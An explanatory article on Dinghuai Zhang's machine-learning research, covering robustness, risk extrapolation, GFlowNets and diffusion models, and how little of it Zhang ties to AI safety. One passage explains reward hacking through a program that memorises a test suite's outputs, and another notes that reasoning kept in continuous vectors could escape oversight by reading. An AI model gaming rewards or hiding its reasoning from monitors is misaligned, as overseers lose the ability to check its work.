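# Dinghuai Zhang's research on robustness, GFlowNets and diffusion models, and its relation to AI safety

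## Zhang's career and public statements on AI safety

Dinghuai Zhang (张鼎怀) is a machine-learning researcher who works mainly on generative models, which learn to produce new objects such as images, molecules or text. Zhang studied mathematics at Peking University, took a PhD at Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal, and then moved to Microsoft Research. Zhang's early papers are about robustness, which means keeping a model accurate when someone tampers with its inputs or when the inputs come from an unfamiliar source. From 2022, many of the papers are about GFlowNets (generative flow networks), models that build an object step by step so that each possible object appears with probability proportional to a score. Later papers apply the same idea to diffusion models, which most image generators use.

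Zhang has said little publicly about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Zhang alone is responsible for one sentence on the subject, which appears on a homepage. A workshop that Zhang helped organise in 2024 produced more text about it, but eight people share responsibility for that text.

### Career

As an undergraduate in Peking University's School of Mathematical Sciences, Zhang worked with Zhanxing Zhu and Bin Dong, who co-authored Zhang's first conference paper, *You Only Propagate Once* (2019). The paper reduced the computation needed to train models to withstand deliberate attacks. For the PhD, Zhang joined Yoshua Bengio's and Aaron Courville's groups at Mila and the University of Montreal, and also interned at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. These details come from Zhang's personal homepage, which is out of date. It still describes Zhang as a PhD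 student and mentions a summer 2024 workshop on structured generative modelling as upcoming.

Other documents give only a rough date for Zhang's move to Microsoft. Microsoft Research credits Zhang, Carles Domingo-Enrich and Yuanqi Du with founding a seminar on generative modelling and sampling at its New England laboratory. The first talk on the schedule took place on 10 June 2025. Founding the seminar does not prove employment, since Du appears on that summer's schedule under both Cornell and Microsoft. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a September 2025 paper on training language models to reason, is firmer evidence because it lists Microsoft Research as Zhang's affiliation. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, still gives a Microsoft email address for Zhang. By October 2026 Domingo-Enrich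 and Du were running the seminar without Zhang, which could mean that Zhang had left Microsoft or just that the organisers had changed.

Dinghuai Zhang's entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, shows the change of subject. By December 2025 it listed 31 conference papers and two journal articles. Six of the first seven conference papers, from 2019 to 2021, are about robustness. Seven of the eleven from 2023 are about GFlowNets. All three from 2025 are about generating images, and that year's preprints shift towards language models.

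Zhang's own lists of papers, one on the homepage and a newer one in *Publications* that runs to late 2025, are shorter. Both omit Risk Extrapolation (REx), a 2021 method for coping with unfamiliar data that bears directly on safety. The lists include only papers on which Zhang is first, joint first or last author, and Zhang was sixth of eight on REx, so its omission is not evidence that Zhang's views changed.

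### Some terms

A model's risk, in the sense these papers use, is its average loss on data from one source, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on a single example. (The "risk" in "AI risk" is the everyday word and has nothing to do with this one.) A source of data with its own distribution is a domain: the X-rays of one hospital, for instance, or the pictures from one camera. Some papers say "environment" instead. If domain e supplies inputs x with correct answers y, the risk of a model f on that domain is

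Rₑ(f) = the average of loss(f(x), y) over the data of domain e.

Ordinary training pools the data and minimises the average loss, which can hide poor performance on part of the data. Suppose nine tenths of the X-rays come from hospital A, where the model's risk is 0.1, and one tenth from hospital B, where it is 0.5. The pooled risk is 0.14, which looks respectable even though the model does much worse at B. It may do worse still at hospital C, which contributed no X-rays. For example, the scanners at A might stamp a small mark on X-rays from the ward with the sickest patients, and the model might have learned to look for that mark, which is absent at C.

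A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means performing well on domains absent from training, such as hospital C.

The X-ray model is a classifier: it takes an input and returns a label. A generative model instead learns a probability distribution over whole objects and draws new ones from it. Diffusion models do this by learning to undo noise. During training, the computer takes a real example z₀ and mixes it with random noise ε. Zhou and colleagues write the standard recipe as

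zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε, with αₜ² + σₜ² = 1,

so that as the time t runs on, α shrinks, σ grows, and the example dissolves into noise. A neural network sees the mixture and learns to predict what the noise was, or equivalently what the clean example was. To generate something new, the process starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little of the noise at each step.

Researchers use a reward, a non-negative score for a finished object, to indicate which objects are good. Suppose three candidate answers to a question have rewards of 6, 3 and 1. A method that maximises reward learns to give the first answer every time. A method that samples in proportion to reward divides each score by their sum, 10, so it gives the answers 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. The sum is called the normalizing constant, usually written Z. It is easy to compute for three answers but infeasible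 for all possible molecules or paragraphs, and much of the mathematics in Zhang's later papers is meant to avoid computing it.

If the raw score r can be negative, exponentiating it gives a usable reward. Zhu and colleagues use exp(βr), where a larger β concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers. Physicists use the opposite sign, making the probability of x proportional to exp(−E(x)), where E(x) is its energy, so lower energy means higher probability.

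Zhu and colleagues favour proportional sampling because, they argue, reward-maximising methods over-optimise whichever kind of solution dominates the reward and neglect rarer ones that are just as valid. This loss of variety is a different problem from reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a reward function while failing at what the reward was meant to measure. A program that only memorises a test suite's expected outputs, for instance, hacks a reward based on passing tests. If the answer with reward 6 in the example were such a program, the maximising method would produce it every time and the proportional method 60 per cent of the time. Proportional sampling would still produce the other answers, which helps if somebody checks them, but it would not correct the faulty score.

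### Zhang's own words on safety

On the homepage, Zhang states a main aim of using generative models to tackle scientific problems across disciplines. Zhang divides this aim into scientific design and discovery, probabilistic methods, and ways of exploring large spaces of possibilities. Zhang then adds in a separate line, "I've also conducted AI safety research (distribution shift, causal representation learning)."

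The first item in the parenthesis has obvious counterparts among the papers, including REx and *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (2021). Causal representation learning aims to make a model's internal features correspond to causes in the world rather than to signs that happen to accompany them. In the X-ray case, the features would correspond to diseased tissue rather than to the scanner's mark. No title on the homepage contains the word "causal". The nearest match is probably the 2021 work on invariance, which looks for relations that hold in every domain, on the reasoning that causal relations should.

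This is a narrow account of safety. Zhang leaves out their papers on deliberate attacks, which many people in the field would count as safety research, and does not include GFlowNets. "I've also conducted" refers to work already done, and the line dates from before the summer of 2024, so it doesn't show what Zhang's interests are at Microsoft.

It is debatable whether research on distribution shift counts as safety research. One of safety researchers' main concerns is that a model may behave well in training and differently afterwards. But a hospital would want a classifier that works on new scanners for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and improving that classifier's accuracy does not address the risk of a capable system pursuing aims its makers never intended. Zhang's line implies that such work is safety research but gives no argument for this, and it is far too little evidence for any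 claim about how dangerous Zhang thinks advanced AI is.

The impact statement in Zhou and colleagues is even less informative. ICML papers include a short statement on their consequences for society, and this one describes the paper's goal as advancing machine learning, language generation and reasoning. It adds that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." Zhang is the last of ten authors and one of the two corresponding authors, but the wording reveals almost nothing about any of them because ICML offers authors nearly the same two sentences as a default.

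The paper concerns language models that produce text by diffusion. Most such models turn their intermediate guesses into definite words at every step, and Zhou and colleagues prove that this loses information. Their model therefore keeps a continuous representation alongside the words, which lets it do part of its reasoning in vectors of numbers. It solved every Sudoku in their test with only two passes, compared with 88.6 per cent for a word-only diffusion model of the same size. But one way to supervise a language model is to read its reasoning, and nobody can read the vectors directly. How much this would weaken oversight depends on how much of the reasoning moves into the vectors, which the Sudoku scores don't measure.

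### The Safe Generative AI workshop

Zhang's most visible connection with AI safety is as a co-organiser of the Safe Generative AI workshop, held in Vancouver on 15 December 2024 as part of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS's *Safe Generative AI* page lists seven other organisers: Yoshua Bengio, Emmanuel Bengio, Ling Pan, Dianbo Liu, Bonaventure F. P. Dossou, Yilun Du and Tailin Wu. According to dblp, five of the seven had already written papers on GFlowNets with Zhang, so the workshop seems to have grown at least partly out of an existing group of collaborators.

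On the conference's page, the organisers of the Safe Generative AI Workshop (2024) wrote that products such as ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion had raised "significant safety concerns", without saying how grave. The workshop's website begins with the much darker statement that many AI researchers believe advanced AI could put human society at risk, especially if it becomes smarter than humans. This statement describes other people's beliefs, and nothing shows which of the eight organisers drafted it or how strongly each of them agreed, so it would be wrong to quote it as Zhang's opinion.

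After such an opening, the list of key concerns is surprisingly down to earth. It has seven entries:

- harmful or biased content
- vulnerability to adversarial attacks, meaning inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a model fail
- privacy and security
- bias and fairness in what models generate
- the ethics of putting generative AI to use
- weak performance on out-of-distribution data
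- overconfidence about how far a model's output can be relied on

None of these entries is specific to systems smarter than humans, and none covers loss of control or deception by a model. Most describe faults that generative models already had in 2024.

The Safe Generative AI Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2024) repeats the seven and adds the robustness and reliability of generative models, safe exploration (with scientific discovery as the example), and evaluation. It also invites work on other related topics, so a paper on loss of control would have fit.

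Several entries are close to Zhang's own research. They had published on adversarial attacks since 2019 and on OOD generalization since 2021. *Predictive Inference with Feature Conformal Prediction* (2023), of which Zhang was a joint first author, relates to overconfidence, since conformal prediction gives ranges for a model's predictions that contain the truth at a chosen rate. Safe exploration for science is close to the main aim on Zhang's homepage. This overlap makes Zhang a natural choice as an organiser, but it doesn't show that they wrote those entries, since several of the other organisers shared the same interests.

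Acceptance at the workshop was a weaker endorsement than acceptance at the main conference. The workshop was meant for work in progress. Authors could submit four to eight pages, including papers under review elsewhere, and the organisers did not archive accepted papers. The tentative timetable left one week, from 2 to 9 October, between the submission deadline and the decisions. Most accepted papers would appear as posters, with spotlight talks for a few and one to three prizes.

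The organisers justified the event partly by its novelty, writing on its NeurIPS page that no workshop had focused on the topic in the previous two years. This claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the same conference hosted a workshop called *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) the day before the event. SoLaR's twelve organisers, who included REx's first author, David Krueger, promised talks on language models and governance, ethics, fairness, safety and alignment, as well as a panel on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more general and more capable models. SoLaR had also met at NeurIPS in December 2023, within the two years.

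The eight organisers could reply that SoLaR covered only language models, while their workshop also covered image generators and models for scientific discovery. If "this topic" means the safety of all generative models, the claim may hold. But language models were the best-known generative models of those two years, and the organisers list them first among their examples.

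## Robustness to attacks and to unfamiliar data

Zhang worked on tampered inputs first, in papers from 2019 and 2020, and then on data from unfamiliar sources, in two papers from 2021.

### Attacks on the input

An attacker can make an image classifier fail by changing pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. They choose the network's parameters θ to solve

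min over θ of the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + η, y) ],

where η is the change to the input and ε limits its size. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change, and the outer minimum trains the network to withstand it.

The search for η makes this training slow. Each small step of the search takes a full forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a full backward pass to work out which way to change each pixel. With 40 steps for every update of θ, training takes about 40 times as much computation as usual.

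Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once* (YOPO), used the fact that the perturbation η enters the network only through the first layer. Their algorithm makes one full pass, records how the loss responds to the first layer's output, and holds that record fixed while it adjusts η several times using the first layer alone. The record goes slightly out of date, so the algorithm refreshes it with another full pass and repeats. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, standard adversarial training with ten steps took 2,713 minutes, and the network then classified 47.0 per cent of attacked images correctly. YOPO, with five full passes and three first-layer adjustments after each, took 476 minutes and reached 48.0 per cent. Its accuracy on untouched images was slightly lower, at 86.7 per cent compared with 87.3. A rival method from the same year reached 47.0 per cent in 667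 minutes, so YOPO's speed advantage over the best alternative was much smaller than its advantage over standard training.

A classifier that survives every attack researchers have tried may still fail against a stronger one. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against all attacks below a certain size. It replaces a classifier f with f̄, the average of f's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so f̄ cannot change suddenly. Suppose there are two classes, f̄ gives the correct one a probability p above ½, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Then no change to the input of Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can flip the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this bound is about 0.64.

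Earlier researchers had derived this bound from a theorem about statistical tests. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, recovered it by optimizing over functions:

guaranteed value = min over g and δ of ḡ(x + δ), subject to ḡ(x) = f̄(x).

Here δ ranges over the permitted attacks and g over every function with values between 0 and 1. Since f is one of those functions, no permitted attack can push f̄ below the minimum. The formulation also works for noise that isn't Gaussian, and the team designed noise that stays closer to the original image. When an attack could change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, this noise raised the share of CIFAR-10 images with a certified correct answer from 25 to 32 per cent. It gave no useful guarantee against such changes on ImageNet, whose images are larger.

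### Risk extrapolation (REx)

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can reasonably be assumed to make only small changes, but X-rays from a new hospital may differ from the old ones by any amount. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021) instead use data from several domains and assume that the differences between them show what kind of change to expect later, though the later changes may be larger. They therefore look for a model whose risk is similar in every training domain.

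Zhang counts research on distribution shift as safety research. Krueger's team made the idea of risk extrapolation public in March 2020 in the preprint *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, which didn't list Zhang as a co-author until later that year. Zhang's name was on it by December. The team seems to have added the preprint's causal theorems between March and December, but the author list doesn't show who contributed them.

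REx has two versions. MM-REx (for "minimax") minimises

max of Σₑ λₑRₑ(f), subject to Σₑ λₑ = 1 and every λₑ ≥ λ_min,

which for m training domains equals

(1 − mλ_min) · maxₑ Rₑ(f) + λ_min · Σₑ Rₑ(f).

With λ_min = 0, this is just the risk on the worst training domain. A negative λ_min gives the worst domain a weight above 1 and subtracts some of the risk on the others, which amounts to extrapolating to imaginary domains more extreme than any in the data. V-REx minimises something simpler,

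Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f)),

where β sets the price of unequal risks. If β grows without limit, or λ_min falls without limit, both versions demand exactly equal risks. Krueger and colleagues expected V-REx to be the more practical of the two, since it is easier to optimise.

Suppose a model must sort images into two classes and can use either their colour or the shape they show. Counting each mistake as a loss of 1, the two rules have these risks:

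| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Sum | Variance | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training favours colour, which gives fewer errors than shape in both training domains. The V-REx objective is 0.30 + 0.0025β for colour and 0.50 for shape, so it favours shape once β exceeds 80. The MM-REx objective is 0.20 − 0.1λ_min for colour and 0.25 for shape, so it favours shape once λ_min is below −0.5. At λ_min = −1, for instance, the weights are 2 and −1, and the objective for colour is 2 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.30. That would be colour's risk if its link to class weakened further by the same amount as between the two training domains.

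In the test domain the link reverses, so colour is right only 10 per cent of the time, while shape is still right 75 per cent of the time. The link's strength already varied in the training data, a sign that it might change. A model that relies on an unstable link does better where the link is stronger, so its risks differ between domains, and REx penalises that difference. This protection would reduce accuracy in a new domain that resembled the training data, where the colour rule would be right about 85 per cent of the time, ten points more than the shape rule.

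### What equal risks can establish

REx grew out of Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), a 2019 method by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues. IRM looks for internal features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every domain, but it does not require the risks to be equal. The two methods behave differently when the mix of inputs changes between domains. Suppose hospital A treats mostly adults and hospital B mostly children, and a model of limited size does worse on children because the pooled data contain few of them. Its risk is therefore higher at B. REx penalises this difference, which pushes the model to devote more of its capacity to children, whereas IRM leaves the capacity divided according to how common each group is.

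Krueger and colleagues also proved that equal risks across domains can identify causes. Their first theorem concerns linear systems, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus normally distributed noise. It assumes that the domains include three different interventions on each input variable, where an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. Under these conditions, if a linear predictor of a target Y has the lowest mean squared error among those whose error is the same in every domain, its weights must be the true causal ones, with zero for every variable that doesn't directly cause Y.

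Three interventions are enough to detect a wrong weight because the risk is quadratic. Suppose some weights are wrong, and consider the wrongly weighted variable that comes last in the causal order. If its weight is off by α and an intervention sets the variable to x, the risk is a quadratic in x with leading term α²x². A quadratic cannot take the same value at three different points, so three interventions that set different values cannot all give equal risks unless α is zero.

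The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The inputs include all the direct causes of Y.
- Domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, never through changes in how Y arises.
- The irreducible noise in Y is the same everywhere.

A second theorem does not assume linearity, but it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs. Even the linear version would require thirty interventions for ten input variables, whereas a developer with X-rays from two hospitals has two domains and no interventions.

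When there are few training domains, equal risks across them may be only weak evidence that a model relies on stable features. Suppose the images in the colour example also have a border whose link to the label is unstable. Predicting from colour gives an error rate of 20 per cent in domain 1 and 10 per cent in domain 2, while predicting from the border gives 10 and 20 per cent. A model that picks one of the two at random, with equal probability, for each image has an error rate of 15 per cent in both domains. Its risks have zero variance and sum to 0.30, compared with 0.50 for a model that uses shape, so minimising the V-REx objective will not select shape, however large β is. If both links reverse at test time, the random model is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

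Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) that IRM has this kind of weakness. In their linear model, IRM can fail unless the training domains outnumber the unstable features. They also applied their analysis to alternatives to IRM, and the border example shows that the same objection applies to at least one of them, REx.

Krueger and colleagues themselves point to the assumption about noise as REx's shortcoming compared with IRM. In their example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

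Y = wX₁ + noise, X₂ = vY + noise.

If the predictor is aX₁ + bX₂, its mean squared error is

(a + w(bv − 1))²σ₁² + (bv − 1)²σ_Y² + b²σ₂²,

where σ₁² is the variance of X₁, and σ_Y² and σ₂² are the variances of the noise in Y and X₂. If only σ₂ varies between domains, the error stays constant only when b = 0. Minimising what remains gives a = w, which is the causal answer. But if only σ_Y varies, the error stays constant only when b = 1/v, and minimising then gives a = 0. The predictor ignores the cause and works backwards from the effect.

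In one simulated task where the noise in Y varied between domains, the mean squared error of REx's weights on non-causal variables was 19.15, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting an estimate of each domain's noise did not solve the problem, and it made results worse when the noise was the same in every domain. Noise would vary in practice if, for example, one hospital's doctors made more diagnostic errors than another's.

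### REx in experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues' Colored MNIST, a test with handwritten digits, has the same structure and error rates as the colour example. On its test domain, V-REx scored 68.7 per cent, IRM 66.9 and ordinary training 17.1, while a perfect shape rule would score 75. However, Krueger and colleagues note that some of these results came from tuning on the test set, which uses information that a developer would lack in practice. The scores are therefore better evidence that a suitable setting exists than that a developer could find it.

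Finding it is hard because the timing of the penalty is critical. The best results came from raising β sharply after about 100 passes through the training data. If the penalty comes too early, the network equalises the risks by giving every image the same answer, and learns nothing. If it comes too late, the network has already memorised the training images, so all the risks are close to zero and there is little difference left to penalise. Ordinary training on Colored MNIST also drives the variance of the risks towards zero if it runs long enough. This seems a more serious problem than the timing, since any network large enough to memorise its training data can equalise its training risks while still relying on colour.

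The team suggested raising the penalty when the network begins to overfit the training domains, which a developer can detect without test data. They based this on Colored MNIST runs and acknowledged that it needed checking on another task.

On more realistic images REx's advantage mostly disappears. V-REx, IRM and ordinary training perform about equally well on DomainBed, a test suite by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz that tunes every method by the same procedure. In an earlier experiment on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with settings chosen on a separate dataset, V-REx had an average accuracy of 71.1 per cent, IRM 70.9 and ordinary training 70.6. In a financial task that treated each year as a domain, neither V-REx nor IRM differed significantly from ordinary training on average.

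REx clearly beat both alternatives on two simulated control tasks. In these tasks, the researchers multiplied a misleading signal by 1 and 2 in the training domains and by 3 at test, so the shift continued the trend in the training data, which matches the assumption behind REx. These results most likely mean that REx helps when the training domains vary in the same way as the eventual shift, and that ordinary image collections seldom vary that way clearly enough.

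V-REx is still used as a baseline, for example in the noisy-label tests of *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025). That paper reserves part of the target domain for choosing settings, which again assumes access to data from where the model will be used. Tuning only on the training domains avoids this assumption, but the settings that look best there may not be best elsewhere. The title of *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026), a study of hyperparameter selection that cites REx, refers to this problem.

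### Subnetworks

Zhang's own contribution to OOD generalization is easier to identify in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, which Zhang lists as a long talk at ICML 2021. Zhang is the first author, with Kartik Ahuja, Yilun Xu, Yisen Wang and Aaron Courville. The paper is about which connections a network should have, whereas REx changes the training objective.

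Its main finding is that a network that relies on a misleading feature can still contain a smaller network that does not. In the colour example, a network that answers by colour may also have learned to detect shape, and removing the right connections would leave a smaller network that answers by shape.

The team's method for finding such a part, Modular Risk Minimization, first trains the full network. It then freezes the weights and learns a mask, a set of on-off switches for parts of the network, with a penalty that favours switching more of them off. Finally, it returns the surviving weights to their initial values and trains the smaller network. Because the mask is separate from the loss, a developer can combine the method with REx or IRM, using the network's structure as well as the penalty on unequal risks to discourage unstable features.

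*Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution* (2022) is part of the same line of research. It lists larger datasets, larger networks such as ResNets, and combinations with other OOD methods as future work, so it was still unclear how well the approach scales.

A mask may also fail to recover a useful feature if the full network has learned to ignore it. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) tested Modular Risk Minimization on images in which an easy but misleading feature predicted the training label perfectly. The full network learned to ignore the other half of the image, which held the feature that would still work at test, and the subnetworks did no better than chance when the easy feature was randomised. The paper concluded that the method needs the misleading feature to be imperfect, predicting perhaps 90 per cent of labels. REx would not help in the perfect case either, because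 a colour rule that is right on every training image has zero risk in every training domain, leaving no variance to penalise.

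## GFlowNets for discrete objects

Zhang's work on GFlowNets is about sampling varied, high-scoring objects given only a way to score them. Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) invented the GFlowNet in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, motivated by drug discovery. A laboratory that tests molecules in large batches wants varied candidates, especially because the score often comes from a cheaper substitute, such as a simulation of how well a molecule binds to a protein, for a later experiment. If a method proposes only the top-scoring molecule, the whole batch depends on the simulation being right.

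### Building an object step by step

A GFlowNet builds an object by starting from an empty one and adding one piece at a time. Each partial or finished object is a state, and a sequence of states from the empty object to a finished one is a trajectory. A neural network learns the forward policy, P_F(s′|s), which is the probability of moving from state s to the next state s′.

Suppose the first step either finishes object C, with reward 5, or leads to a partial object M. From M, the second step finishes either A, with reward 1, or B, with reward 2. The normalizing constant Z is 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. Bengio and colleagues compare the process to water flowing through a network of pipes. Of the eight units that leave the start, five flow to C and three to M. From M, one unit flows to A and two to B. The forward policy chooses each step with probability proportional to its flow, so the first step picks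 C with probability 5/8. A appears with probability 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8, and B with probability 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4.

Reward maximization would return only C. A user who wants C more often, but not every time, can raise the rewards to a power. Squaring them gives 1, 4 and 25, which increases C's share from 63 to 83 per cent.

Most real objects, however, can be reached by several routes. For example, a chemist can draw the same molecule by adding its atoms in many orders. A method that treats every route as a separate object samples x in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of routes to x. If ten routes led to A and one each to B and C, A's probability would be 10/17, or 59 per cent, although it has the lowest reward. The method would also sample large molecules too often, because they have the most routes.

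GFlowNets avoid this with a backward policy, P_B(s|s′), which gives the probability that the state before s′ was s. It plays no part in generating objects. Its job in training is to divide each object's reward among the routes that lead to it. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, turned this into a condition that must hold for every trajectory from the empty object s₀ to a finished object sₙ = x:

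Z · P_F(s₁|s₀) · … · P_F(sₙ|sₙ₋₁) = R(x) · P_B(s₀|s₁) · … · P_B(sₙ₋₁|sₙ).

This is enough because summing both sides over all the trajectories that end at x gives Z times the probability of x on the left and, since the backward probabilities sum to 1, R(x) on the right. In the original example each object has one route, so every backward probability is 1, and the condition for A is 8 × 3/8 × 1/3 = 1. If A had ten routes and the backward policy gave each of them 1/10, each route would have probability 1/80, and their total would still be 1/8.

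During training, the network produces the two policies and an estimate of Z. The loss on a trajectory is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. The trajectories need not come from the current policy, so a developer can add random steps to explore. Earlier objectives compared the flow into and out of one state, or the flow across one step. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) notes that these objectives need many updates to carry information about the final reward back to the early steps, especially on long trajectories. Trajectory balance links the reward to every step in a single update.

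GFlowNets are closer to reinforcement learning than the three-object example suggests. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness, can also sample in proportion to reward when each object has only one route. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on their theory, shows that the equivalence with GFlowNets extends to objects with several routes once the reward is suitably corrected. The distinctive contribution of GFlowNets was therefore handling multiple routes correctly, rather than proportional sampling itself.

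### Learning the reward from data

Training a GFlowNet requires a reward function, but researchers often have only a set of examples. In *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling*, Zhang, Malkin and colleagues (2022) learn the reward function and the GFlowNet together, using a method called EB-GFN (energy-based GFlowNet). They model strings of D bits, such as black-and-white images. One network learns an energy function E(x), and the GFlowNet's reward is exp(−E(x)).

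When an energy function is fitted to data, each update lowers the energy of a real example x and raises the energy of a contrasting sample x′ drawn from the model's current distribution. Without the contrasting samples, the network could give every string a low energy. These samples are hard to produce. The usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), moves from string to string by changing a few bits at a time. If the likely strings form separate clusters, MCMC rarely crosses the unlikely ones in between. A GFlowNet starts from a blank string and fills it in, so it can reach any cluster directly.

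Each round of training has four steps:

1. The algorithm obtains a trajectory, either by filling in a blank string with the forward policy or by taking a training example and erasing its bits with the backward policy.
2. It updates the GFlowNet by trajectory balance, with the current energy function supplying the reward.
3. It takes a training example x, erases K of its bits and refills them to make x′. An acceptance test then corrects for errors in the GFlowNet, and keeps x in place of x′ if the test fails.
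4. It lowers E(x) and raises E(x′).

Proposals from a perfectly trained GFlowNet would always pass the acceptance test. In some experiments, K grows from 1 to D. When K = D, x′ is an entirely new string.

The first test used the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. From 2,000 sampled grids, the algorithm had to recover the coupling strength between every pair of spins. On grids of 100 spins with the weakest coupling, EB-GFN scored 6.1 on a logarithmic accuracy scale, while two MCMC baselines, Gibbs sampling and Gibbs-With-Gradients (GWG), both scored 4.8. EB-GFN had no advantage at the three strongest coupling settings. This fits poorly with the method's rationale, because strong positive coupling separates the likely grids into two clusters, mostly up and mostly down, which is where a GFlowNet should help most.

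The second test used seven patterns of points in the plane, such as spirals and a checkerboard, with each point coded as 32 bits. Zhang and colleagues compared EB-GFN with an MCMC method and with two versions of ALOE, which learns a local search. The larger version, ALOE+, is about thirty times the size of the smaller one. They write that EB-GFN had the best likelihood on all seven patterns, but in their table the small ALOE did better on one. EB-GFN's clearest win was on the checkerboard, where its negative log-likelihood was 20.70, compared with 21.14 for ALOE+ (lower is better).

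Most of EB-GFN's other leads were a few hundredths or less. *Improving Generative Flow Networks with Path Regularization* (2022) reran EB-GFN and got scores within 0.02 of the originals, but those differences would put it behind ALOE+ on two patterns. The results are reproducible, but EB-GFN has a clear advantage only on the checkerboard.

The third test used four sets of binary images: handwritten characters, silhouettes and two versions of the MNIST digits. The negative log-likelihoods were:

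| Images | EB-GFN | GWG | Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 185.6 | 188.8 | 475.6 |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 112.6 | 115.0 | 133.9 |
| MNIST, dynamic version | 105.8 | 108.3 | 162.3 |
| MNIST, static version | 102.4 | 99.4 | 173.6 |

EB-GFN beat GWG by about two or three points on three datasets and lost by three on the fourth. It also has to train a second network, which makes most sense if somebody will use the sampler afterwards.

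### Diffusion models as GFlowNets

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Generative Models with GFlowNets and Beyond*, argue that many familiar generative models are GFlowNets with particular choices of policy. A diffusion model is the most useful case. Its trajectory runs from pure noise, s₀, to a finished image, sₙ. The forward policy is the denoising step, a normal distribution whose mean the network learns:

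P_F(sᵢ₊₁|sᵢ) = Normal(μᵢ(sᵢ), βᵢ).

The backward policy is the step that adds noise, which usually involves no learning:

P_B(sᵢ|sᵢ₊₁) = Normal(√(1−βᵢ) · sᵢ₊₁, βᵢ).

The terms can be confusing here, because diffusion researchers usually call the noising direction "forward". The true distribution of images takes the place of R(x)/Z. Trajectory balance then requires the probability of denoising along a path to equal the probability of picking the finished image from the data and adding noise back along the same path. Zhang and colleagues prove that minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between these two distributions over paths, is equivalent to ordinary diffusion training.

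They also derived a new training method from this correspondence, which makes it more than a relabelling. Nobody can compute R(x) for a photograph. But if trajectory balance holds, the ratio of forward to backward probability is R(x)/Z on every path to x, so any two paths to the same photograph must have the same ratio. A developer can therefore penalise the difference between the two ratios without knowing the reward. The team used this penalty to learn the noise levels βᵢ, which standard training fixes in advance.

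On CIFAR-10 the new method improved the FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 10.62 to 10.06, and the negative log-likelihood from 4.28 to 4.16. A rival way of learning the noise levels reached a negative log-likelihood of 4.20 but made the FID slightly worse. The gains were small, and the team presented them as a demonstration on a small model, with 100 denoising steps instead of the original 1,000 and a quarter of the training. The correspondence probably mattered more for letting researchers train a diffusion model from a reward, as Zhang later did.

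Zhang and colleagues point out that although diffusion models and GFlowNets have the same structure, they usually solve different problems. Someone training an image generator has a dataset of good images, while someone training a GFlowNet has a function that scores an object only after the sampler has proposed it. The GFlowNet sampler must therefore find good objects itself, which Zhang and colleagues consider the harder problem.

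### Graphs, random rewards and random transitions

Combinatorial optimization problems have few good solutions, but any solution can be scored exactly. *Let the Flows Tell* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2023) applies GFlowNets to four such problems on graphs. One is to find the largest independent set, meaning the largest set of vertices in which no two are neighbours. At each step the GFlowNet adds a vertex and rules out its neighbours, so every finished set is independent. The reward is exp(size/T), where a smaller temperature T favours larger sets more strongly.

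On graphs of 800 to 1,200 vertices, the GFlowNet's sets averaged 37.48 vertices, compared with 32.32 for a reinforcement-learning method and 43.15 for KaMIS, a solver specialised for this problem. The GFlowNet took about four minutes on the test graphs, excluding training, while KaMIS took about two hours. The GFlowNet is therefore useful as a fast approximation but does not replace the solver.

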